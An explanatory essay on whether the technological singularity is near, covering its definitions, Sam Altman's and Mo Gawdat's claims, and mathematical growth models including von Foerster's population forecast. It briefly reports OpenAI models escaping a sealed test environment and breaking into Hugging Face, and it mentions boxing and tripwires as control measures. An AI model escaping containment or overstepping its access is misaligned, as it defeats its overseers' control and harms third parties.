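# Is the Technological Singularity Near Enough to Plan For?

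## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a supposed point past which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the change, as machines become able to design better machines and progress speeds up from there. The word has other meanings too. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. People disagree over whether the singularity is near partly because they are predicting dates for different events.

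### From Ulam to Kurzweil

Mathematicians were the first to use the word "singularity". The function y = 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, because y grows past any limit as x shrinks toward zero, and the function has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. The event horizon is a surface of finite size some distance out from the centre. Anything that crosses it cannot come back, even though it has not yet reached the centre.

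The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history appears in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not refer to thinking machines.

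In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats this passage as the basic argument for a singularity.

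Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machines more intelligent than people. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes the piece's central image, in which people create intelligences greater than their own and history then reaches a point that nobody can see past, much as nobody can see into the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole.

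Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a NASA symposium the version that most people now cite, in which the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He was a bit inconsistent about its essence, which he described as superhuman intelligence in one place and an "intellectual runaway" in another. He also described routes to it other than AI. Computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely enough to computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.

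*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), redefined the singularity from a point to a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. Kurzweil based this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. In his version, people merge with their machines. He stated that growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. He thought in 2005 that the early stages had already begun.

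### Today's AI, and the terms for what might follow

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he guessed well about the ingredients, at least. Today's leading systems are built around large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes out the rules by which a model answers, as a programmer does for a traditional program. During training, the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training reward good answers. People choose the objective, as Klainerman stresses, but the model's skill comes from the data, so developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. The weights stop changing once training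 ends.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions vary. Chalmers sets the bar for human-level AI at the intelligence of an average human; requiring a top specialist's ability in every field would put its arrival later. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers requires it to exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

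Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps build its successor, which helps build the next. People may or may not be involved in the loop, though some writers, including the *Newsweek* journalist Tom Sanders in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), use the term only when they are not. Klainerman's examples show that "self-improvement" can refer to very different processes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at the next rewrite. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman thinks none of them comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

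### Four senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of AI, complained that people mash separate theses into "Singularity paste". He sorted the theses into three schools, and Chalmers later distinguished strict, core and loose senses of the term. Together, their lists give four senses.

**A curve that reaches infinity.** Chalmers's example runs like this. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years. That successor thinks twice as fast, so it finishes the next machine in one year, the one after takes six months, and the total is

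2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many generations. Physics rules out the ending, as Chalmers says himself, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. So no measurement could ever show that this singularity had happened. The most anyone could observe is doubling times that keep shrinking on schedule until something breaks the pattern. The curve does not need clever machines, either. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people invent more technology and more technology feeds more people. Its formula sends population to infinity with no AI anywhere.

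Good's idea of an **intelligence explosion** requires much less. An explosion occurs if a chain of AI systems, each designed mainly by the one before, ends in superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares the chain to nuclear fission: each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Nothing has to become infinite, and the process can be slow. Chalmers allows decades for the step from better-than-human AI to superintelligence. Explosions could also differ in how much of the physical economy they involve. The research group Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and from one that needs AI to improve chip production too.

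Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, so it passes the human level without speeding up. People might well be shocked anyway, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

**A limit to prediction.** In this sense, the singularity is a point beyond which people can't foresee events, which Vinge compared to a black hole. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. Knowing where it will move requires playing at its level, so nobody can foresee what minds far better than human ones will do. The limit would be reached if informed people did no better than guesswork, over a lasting period, on questions they used to get right. That might happen without any superhuman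 mind, since the conversation Ulam reported required only accelerating change in technology and ways of life. This sense is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's approach, because making predictions by extending a smooth curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the limit does not exist.

**A period of very fast change.** Kurzweil's definition is the easiest to meet, mostly because nobody has settled how fast the change must be. Testing it would require choosing a measure and a threshold in advance, such as ten years' worth of research, at the 2020 pace, in a single year. Such a period could begin and end without superintelligence. Vinge considered that possibility, called it "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and did not think it deserved to be called a singularity. The fast period could even be the start of a slowdown, because change on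 an S-shaped growth curve is fastest at the midpoint. Sandberg notes that some writers have used "singularity" for that midpoint.

### Sam Altman's three statements

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has said where the world stands relative to the singularity three times in eighteen months. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On a podcast released on July 25, 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment" (Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, *Fortune*, 2026). On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders.

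No single sense of "the singularity" makes all three statements true. If the singularity has one starting point, whether it is a moment or a period, we can't be in it in July and on the eve of it in December. The inconsistency comes from the July statement. The oldest statement, "past the event horizon", is compatible with "on the eve", because something that has crossed an event horizon has not yet arrived at the singularity.

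Altman's June 2025 essay is mainly about fast change. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that progress is "one smooth curve". He also touched on an intelligence explosion, describing the use of AI tools in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this is different from a system rewriting its own code without people. The essay doesn't fit well with the idea of the singularity as a limit to prediction, because he forecast in it that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

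The July remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News's Max Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. Elon Musk agreed that the singularity was here. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he doubted it because the models were still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. The break-in was a serious security failure, but it isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the models did not build a better model.

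By December, Altman described "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a button nobody had pressed yet, and thought it would need limits. He also said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do. By this account, both the intelligence explosion and the limit to prediction are still ahead. So if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, the June 2025 claim is defensible as a description of an early form of the self-improvement loop, the December 2026 claim may turn out true, and the July 2026 claim was false. If it means very fast change, the June and July claims are defensible and the December claim is wrong.

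*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge's slides for a 2005 conference, describes a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end are open to debate. On a charitable reading, Altman may have just moved the beginning, and two of the three remarks were offhand ones on podcasts. But a singularity whose start can move after the fact is compatible with almost anything, so it doesn't help someone trying to plan.

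Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered the July claim the same month in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argue that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge's 1993 essay, and that it requires a system to improve itself repeatedly and machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. They conclude that today's AI meets neither condition. A model's weights do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data that people curate and tens of thousands of chips. They grant that models generate training data and write code for the software around them, but say that people start every round of improvement. On the second condition, they deny that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale,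 since AI is better than nearly everyone at drafting a contract but very bad at some things any child can do.

Their conclusion looks right for July 2026 if the question is about an intelligence explosion, but some steps in their argument are weaker. "Singularity" has no single precise meaning, even within Vinge's essay. The frozen weights also matter less than they suggest, because Good's machine designs a better machine and doesn't need to rewire itself while running. A model that planned and carried out the whole training of its successor would fit Good's description even if its own weights never changed. The lack of a single scale for intelligence does make it hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, and Chalmers admits that his argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems. But to start an intelligence explosion, AI has to surpass people only at building AI.

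The reply rests on the observation that people still started and directed each round. That described how laboratories worked in 2026, and it could change gradually. It also doesn't refute the claim that the world has entered a period of very fast change. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a commentator named Szczerba, who distinguished between the two questions, saying that AI is "advancing unusually fast" and that there is "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control".

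## Mo Gawdat's argument, step by step

Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian-born engineer, has argued to a wide public since 2021 that the singularity is near. His authority rests largely on his years as chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. According to The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), the programme note to one of his podcast interviews, he worked at IBM, NCR and Microsoft before joining Google in 2007, moved to Google X in 2013 and left in 2018. He wrote code into his fifties, but his job at Google X was connecting inventions with the market, not AI research.

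Gawdat traces his alarm to a room full of robot arms, each with a basket of children's toys in front of it. Nobody had programmed the arms to grip. When an arm reached down and failed, it showed its empty claw to a camera, and the system logged that this movement had not worked on that material. Gawdat walked past and assumed the arms would never succeed. In the version he told in June 2023, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, one arm picked up a yellow ball on a Friday, he joked about the millions spent on a yellow ball, and on Monday every arm was picking up yellow balls. He told the journalist Hugo Rifkind a faster version, in which all the arms succeeded the next day and could lift anything two days after that, and said, "And then it hit me that they are children."

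The story illustrates that machines can find a skill by trial and error, and that once one machine has it, the others can have it almost at once. But the arms got better at a task that engineers had chosen, and they did not design better arms. Gawdat also came away believing that AI is sentient. His argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on that belief, though his remedy partly relies on it.

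### The seven steps

Gawdat's 2021 book *Scary Smart* reduces the argument to three "inevitables": nobody will stop AI, it will become far smarter than people, and bad things will happen. The reasons he gives in interviews expand the argument to seven steps.

1. AI's power keeps doubling. Gawdat told Thought Economics to picture a doubling, then "double it again and double it again every year". He thinks people miss this because they expect the next ten years to bring as much change as the last ten. He doesn't say what quantity is doubling.

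2. AI learns by itself. "We tell them how to learn," he said of the machines in a speech to investors in May 2023, which appears as Gawdat (2023), in *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*. By August 2025, in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he had gone further. Once the best engineer available is an AI, he argued, a company will hire that AI to build the next one, and its rivals will copy the move. This is Good's intelligence explosion with a recruitment department.

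3. Competition makes stopping impossible. "AI will not be stopped," he said in June 2023, because of "humanity's inability to trust the other guy". He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both held back. Google can't stop while its rivals continue, nor can the United States while China continues.

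4. AI will surpass us. In the investor speech, he said that he and others who had built such systems had "absolutely no doubt in our minds". His mechanism then was assembly. All the world's self-driving software amounts to the driving part of one brain, and joining enough such parts would produce AGI. By 2025 he was putting more weight on AI that improves itself.

5. We cannot predict or control what is smarter than us. "We cannot control them because they are smarter," he told Thought Economics, and added that the smartest hacker in the room always gets through. IET's *Book review Scary Smart by Mo Gawdat* sums up the book's picture of the gap: if AI becomes Einstein, people will be flies.

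6. This is close. In June 2023 he described a model ten times as smart as Einstein and said, "It could be a few months away."

7. So we must act now. "Government needs to act now," he said in the same interview, and "we are late".

The third step has held up well so far. In 2023 Elon Musk and a group of scientists asked for a six-month halt, Gawdat said it was impossible, and the laboratories carried on. But his own evidence doesn't show that a halt is impossible. He often cites a 14-year-old writing AI code in a garage, whom no treaty could reach. In August 2025, though, he agreed with his interviewer, Steven Bartlett, that only five or six companies make the leading language models, and they would be much easier to regulate than every programmer in a garage. His best answer is DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that, by his account, matched those models at a thirtieth of the cost and let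 anyone download the result. If costs keep falling like that, the number of developers will grow and his garage example will become relevant again.

Gawdat also undercuts the step with one of his examples. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he argues that the Americans built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, though the Germans had already dropped the effort. He says the world might never have had nuclear weapons if the Americans had listened to reason. That would mean the race resulted from bad information and better information might have stopped it, which could also be true of an AI race.

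The fifth step joins a claim about prediction with one about control. Gawdat's definition of the singularity concerns prediction. AI Magazine (2023) reports him comparing the singularity to the edge of a black hole and saying, "Nobody really knows which way we will go." Yet in the Info-Tech interview he forecasts in detail that rival powers will hand their armies to AI, that a general will one day order a million deaths, and that the AI will refuse and settle the matter with the other side's AI in a microsecond. He expects utopia to follow. He reasons that intelligence brings order to a universe that tends toward disorder, and that the greatest intelligence does so with the least waste, which rules out war.

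Even if that were good physics, an efficient mind wouldn't have to be kind. Gawdat gives a counterexample himself when he compares people to the insects that farmers kill, without ill will, by spraying their fields. His forecast of utopia is also hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can predict a mind far above our own, because the forecast depends on predicting that such a mind will be gentle.

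Gawdat told Thought Economics that no developer uses the textbook precautions for controlling AI, such as tripwires (automatic alarms that shut a system down) or boxing (sealing it off from the outside world). That is no longer true, since OpenAI was running its models in a sealed environment in July 2026. The models got out, which fits his point about hackers, but one escape can't settle whether the smarter party always wins.

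### The printing press

In Thought Economics, Gawdat also answers a common objection, that the printing press was a singularity too and humanity survived it. He replies that the press, and nearly everything since, "conformed completely to our will". A programmer wrote code, for example, and the machine ran it as written. AI and gene editing are different, in his view, because they act independently and can replicate. Someone who releases a gene-edited rat into the wild cannot reverse the change once the rat has bred.

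Gawdat has found a real difference between AI and the printing press. An AI agent chooses its own steps toward a goal, sometimes including steps its makers would have forbidden, whereas a press cannot choose what to print. So the fact that people came through earlier upheavals is less reassuring than it sounds.

The reply gives weaker support to the claim that the future has become unpredictable. Printers controlled their presses, but nobody in Gutenberg's workshop foresaw the Reformation. Gawdat lists social media among the technologies that people "managed to master somehow", but he complained to Bartlett in 2023 that we are all "slaves to the Instagram recommendation engine". People have never been able to predict what millions of others will do with a tool just because they can control it. AI adds a second source of surprise, because the tool itself can behave unexpectedly. That is a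 good reason to worry about control, but it has no bearing on whether the singularity is near.

### An IQ of 1600

Gawdat uses IQ scores to show how large the gap will be. On May 10, 2023, he told the investors that on "some assumptions" GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was ten times more intelligent than Einstein, "giving it an IQ of 1600". In the interview released three weeks later, on June 1, he instead gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155 and Einstein 160, and said a future model ten times smarter would score 1600.

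A score of 1600 means nothing, because of how IQ works. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, at 15. A score states how a person ranks among other people. Einstein's supposed 160 (there is no known record of him taking a test) is four standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches. Among eight billion people, the highest score one would expect is roughly 195. For 1600 the sum is

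(1600 − 100) / 15 = 100 standard deviations,

and if scores followed the usual bell curve that far, about one person in 10^2,174 would reach it. No test could award such a score, since there is nobody to rank the candidate against.

The multiplication fails as well. IQ has no zero that stands for "no intelligence", so ten times 160 makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C. Multiplying Einstein's distance from the average by ten instead would put "ten times Einstein" at 700. Gawdat's method also gives implausible results for earlier models. He said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 scored 155, then GPT-3.5 scored 15.5, more than five standard deviations below the average person, even though students were handing in essays it had written.

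Gawdat's underlying point, that people may be unable to follow the reasoning of something much cleverer than they are, doesn't depend on the numbers. Step 4 requires only that machines overtake us. But the comparison with Einstein and the flies requires an enormous gap, and the IQ figures were his evidence for its size. "A billion times smarter" has the same defect as those figures, because there is no unit of smartness to multiply. He still uses numbers this way. The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), the note to his June 2026 interview, promises an explanation of how AI can give you "a 400-point IQ boost".

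### His dates

Gawdat has offered many dates, and the table lists the main ones in the order he gave them. The earliest come from the publisher's description of Gawdat in *Scary Smart* and from Shortform, a site that summarises books. The latest comes from *Mo Gawdat* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on the Greek site Techblog.

| Said in | Forecast | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
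| 2021 | Machines smarter than people, perhaps as soon as 2029 | Shortform | Not due |
| 2021 | AI a billion times smarter than people by 2049 | Gawdat | Not due, and no way to measure it |
| May 2023 | AGI smarter than humans "by 2025 at the latest" | Gawdat | Missed |
| May 2023 | AI's troubled "teenage stage" from 2027 to 2037 | Gawdat | Not due |
| June 2023 | AI a billion times smarter by 2045 | The Singju Post | Not due, and no way to measure it |
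| June 2023 | Furlough schemes for workers displaced by AI within a year | The Singju Post | Missed |
| June 2023 | The pivotal moment in 2037, where he "used to say 2055" | The Singju Post | Not due |
| August 2025 | AGI by "2026, latest" | The Singju Post | Due now; he declared it met in June |
| August 2025 | A dystopia of 12 to 15 years, with "a clear slip in 27" | The Singju Post | Not due |
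| June 2026 | AGI already here; 30 percent of jobs gone by 2027 | The Diary Of A CEO | AGI depends on the definition; jobs not due |
| September 2026 | The world unrecognisable by the end of 2027 | Βλαχάκης | Not due |

Gawdat's date for machines overtaking people has changed the most, from 2029 to 2025, then to 2026, and finally to a date already past. In August 2025 he recalled having said 2027 in 2023. He may have said that somewhere, but he told the investors 2025. The 2025 forecast was wrong, since seven months into that year he still placed AGI in the future, and at the end of it no system could do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

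In June 2026, according to the programme note, Gawdat said that AGI "has already arrived". The note's date of 2027 refers to his forecast about jobs. Whether he was right about AGI depends on how it is defined, but he was wrong by the definition he used in August 2025, when he agreed with the physicist Max Tegmark that AGI would be better than humans at everything, including running companies. A month after Gawdat's announcement, Riemer and Peter could still point to things that any child does better than AI.

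The shift from 2049 to 2045 may be only a slip, because he presented 2045 as the book's own figure. Either date is hard to reconcile with yearly doubling, since a billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings. If machines match people in 2029 and are a billion times smarter by 2049, their intelligence must double every eight months.

He has been more consistent about when the hard years begin. In 2023, 2025 and 2026, he said serious trouble would start in 2027. He deserves some credit for keeping to that date, and for writing in 2020, before ChatGPT, that AI was about to matter a great deal. He is less consistent about when the trouble ends. In the Info-Tech interview, he first puts the full handover to AI 12 to 15 years away, then minutes later says 5 to 7 years, "maybe 12 years at most".

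Most of his forecasts for 2027 are too vague to be proved wrong. People could always disagree, for example, about whether the world has become unrecognisable. His jobs forecast is nearly specific enough to test. It doesn't specify the country or whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, but a loss of 30 percent of jobs would show up in any country's employment figures.

### Raising the machines

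If nobody can stop AI (step 3) or control it (step 5), step 7 can recommend little beyond influencing the machines' goals, and Gawdat puts his hope there. He says AI is a child that learns from watching us. His parable is Superman, an infant with enormous powers who became a hero because the Kents brought him up to protect and serve. He would have had the same powers if they had taught him to rob banks. Gawdat told Bartlett in 2023 that "the way you chat with AI today" is how it will form its ethics. He reckoned it would be enough if 1 percent of people, or about 80 million, behaved as good parents, but he didn't explain how he arrived at the figure.

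The mechanism is weaker than Gawdat suggests. Being polite to a model teaches it nothing because, as Riemer and Peter pointed out, its weights are frozen. Human conduct does affect later models, though more slowly, because developers may train them on conversations, and anything people post publicly can end up in the training data. But developers select that data and choose which answers to reward. On the usual account of how these systems learn, developers therefore have far more influence than anyone else, contrary to Gawdat's claim to the investors that the "real teachers of AI are not the developers".

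Rifkind challenged the same weak point in a different way. Gawdat had already given up hope that the people who build and use AI commercially, from advertisers to Facebook, would change direction. If those few thousand people won't change, Rifkind asked, why should it be easier to change everybody else? "It's not," said Gawdat. "But it is the only way."

Gawdat could have added that a company that stops building AI loses ground to its rivals, while someone who is kind online loses little, so the prisoner's dilemma that traps developers doesn't trap the rest of us. That makes good conduct easier, but it doesn't make it likely across millions of people, or effective if developers filter the results. Even if his plan were the only one left, it might not work, and it is the only one left only if steps 3 and 5 are true in their absolute form. If a handful of companies can be slowed or supervised,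 even partly, working on those companies looks much more promising than trying to change how millions of people behave.

Gawdat's one proposal aimed at companies is a tax. In a June 2023 conversation with Bartlett, he wanted governments to tax AI-powered businesses at 98 percent, to slow them down and pay for the people they displace. Later in the conversation he put the rate at 70 or 80 percent. Bartlett said he would move to Dubai and build his AI there. Gawdat agreed with the objection and said he had never claimed to have an answer.

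By August 2025, Gawdat had stopped believing that good parenting could prevent the bad years. "There's no escaping that," he said of the coming dystopia, which he blames on people using AI rather than on AI itself. He now saw the handover to AI as the way out, though he told Info-Tech that people can still affect how long the dystopia lasts and how bad it gets. *Alive* (Gawdat, 2026), his follow-up to *Scary Smart*, was written with an AI character named Trixie and comes with a thirteen-step framework that its publisher describes as a way of coping with the changes.

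## Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

Mo Gawdat's argument, like most popular arguments that the singularity is near, starts from doubling. A quantity that doubles every year gets large quickly, but it stays finite and never reaches a date after which it behaves differently. Exponential growth alone therefore never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Exponential growth has no turning point. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and double the amount on each square after that. Halfway through, the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, or one large field's worth. By the last square he owes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil says the trouble starts in the second half of the board, which is true for the emperor because his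 supply of rice is limited. But the growth follows the same rule throughout, with every square holding one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. On a graph, the place where an exponential curve seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

Growth has to be faster than exponential to reach infinity in a finite time, and even that isn't always enough. If steady doubling brings about a singularity, it must therefore do so by passing some outside limit, such as how fast people can adapt.

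### Three classes of growth

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares many possible growth laws in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and three of them cover most of the argument about the singularity. Let A be the size of whatever is growing, dA/dt the speed at which it grows, and k a constant.

dA/dt = kA

This is exponential growth. A rises by the same percentage in every unit of time.

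dA/dt = kA log A

Here the percentage growth rate rises slowly, with the logarithm of A. The solution is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent grows exponentially. A soon becomes extremely large but is finite at every date.

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), where ε is any number above zero

This is hyperbolic growth. The percentage rises with a power of A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the table, all three start at 10 and initially grow at 10 percent a year. The logarithms are base 10, and ε is 1.

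| Year | Exponential: dA/dt = 0.1A | Doubly exponential: dA/dt = 0.1A log A | Hyperbolic: dA/dt = 0.01A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 35.0 | infinite |
| 20 | 73.9 | 242 | no value |
| 50 | 1,484 | 590 million | no value |
| 100 | 220,000 | 8.6 × 10^76 | no value |

Doubling times explain the difference. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take forever. Under hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. Under doubly exponential growth, doubling times also shrink toward zero, roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but the sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings still take forever.

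Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. He thinks people miss this because economists usually write growth as A raised to some power, and with that formula anything faster than exponential does reach infinity. He also shows that it is harder to reach infinity through a loop in which each AI system builds the next.

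Even if growth is truly hyperbolic, the date when it reaches infinity could be almost any time. In the table's example, that date is 10 years divided by ε, so A becomes infinite after 10 years if ε is 1, a century if ε is 0.1, and a thousand years if ε is 0.01. After five years, A would be 16.7 with ε at 0.1, compared with 16.5 under plain exponential growth. Noisy data would not distinguish these two curves, although only the first ever reaches infinity.

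### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best test of a forecast like this comes from demography. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot wrote in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

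Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people, who can talk to one another and cooperate, so that a larger population may get better at keeping itself alive. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), a later re-analysis, gives the same constants. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. This is the hyperbolic class, with ε very close to 1. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7 percent.

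The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the exact day was a joke and that the fine print of von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

The next table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. The last column gives how long the population would take to double, according to the formula.

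| Date | Formula | Real population | Doubling time in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 34 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 14 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.5 years |
| January 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 5 months |

In 1960 there were more people than the formula gave, and that was still true in 1987, when the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The formula gives 4.7 billion for that year, and the real figure was about 5 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, writes that the formula stopped working in the 1990s, which matches the arithmetic, since the curve overtakes the real population in about 1995.

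*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the visible departure to the late 1970s instead. Both dates make sense, because one can look at the growth rate or the total. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year. By 1980 it was about 1.8 percent, when the formula implied 2.1 percent and rising. The total was already above the curve and stayed above it for another fifteen years, so anyone who watched only the total would have learned very late that the trend had ended.

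The trend ended because birth rates fell. Growth was so fast in 1960 because better medicine, sanitation and food had already cut death rates, while the average woman still had about five children. Today she has a little over two. Biology would have ended the trend anyway, since under the formula the population would have been doubling in less time than a pregnancy takes by January 2026, but the trend failed decades earlier.

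Yakovenko (2025) revisited the question in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If growth is hyperbolic, a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that reaches zero in the year of the singularity. He found that the graph is straight only from about 1700 to 2000, not for the whole two thousand years that von Foerster had fitted. Growth before 1700 was much slower. Extended forward, the straight part reaches zero in 2030, only four years later than the date predicted in 1960, but the data bend away from it after 2000.

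He explains the hyperbolic growth with two equations. In one, technology and knowledge speed up population growth, and in the other, population speeds up the growth of technology and knowledge. If either stood still, the other would grow exponentially, but when each feeds the other, the growth can be hyperbolic. (Michael Kremer's model of people and inventions works in much the same way.) On this account, the loop broke after the 1960s because better technology no longer led to more births, even though technology kept improving. One weak link is enough to stop runaway growth in any feedback loop, including one made of AI systems, and this may happen even when there is still room to grow.

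Yakovenko also forecasts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then fall, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. This looks like a second case of a curve that fits past data well but gives an unreliable date. His curve fits three centuries of data, but his own figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and the world has been adding around 70 million people a year, so the population should pass his maximum by about 2026. He allows that the decline could come a decade or two late.

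### Why a good fit gave a bad date

A curve that stays within about 7 percent of the data for nearly two thousand years sounds like strong evidence, and von Foerster and his colleagues wrote as if it was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they needed to extend the curve by only 4 percent of the time it already covered.

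But over that 4 percent of the time, the population was predicted to go from 3 billion to infinity. All the data came from a world whose population had never grown much faster than 2 percent a year. The date depended on what would happen when growth reached 4, 14 and 100 percent a year, and nobody had ever seen a human population grow like that. The estimates from Charlemagne to Napoleon do get closer together, but that shows only how precisely the date can be located if growth is assumed to be hyperbolic. That assumption was the weak part of the forecast, and the error margins didn't account for the chance that it was wrong.

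The data could not determine the date even on that assumption. Yakovenko describes a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted population figures up to 2000 with curves that reach a singularity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date fit reasonably well with a slightly different exponent.

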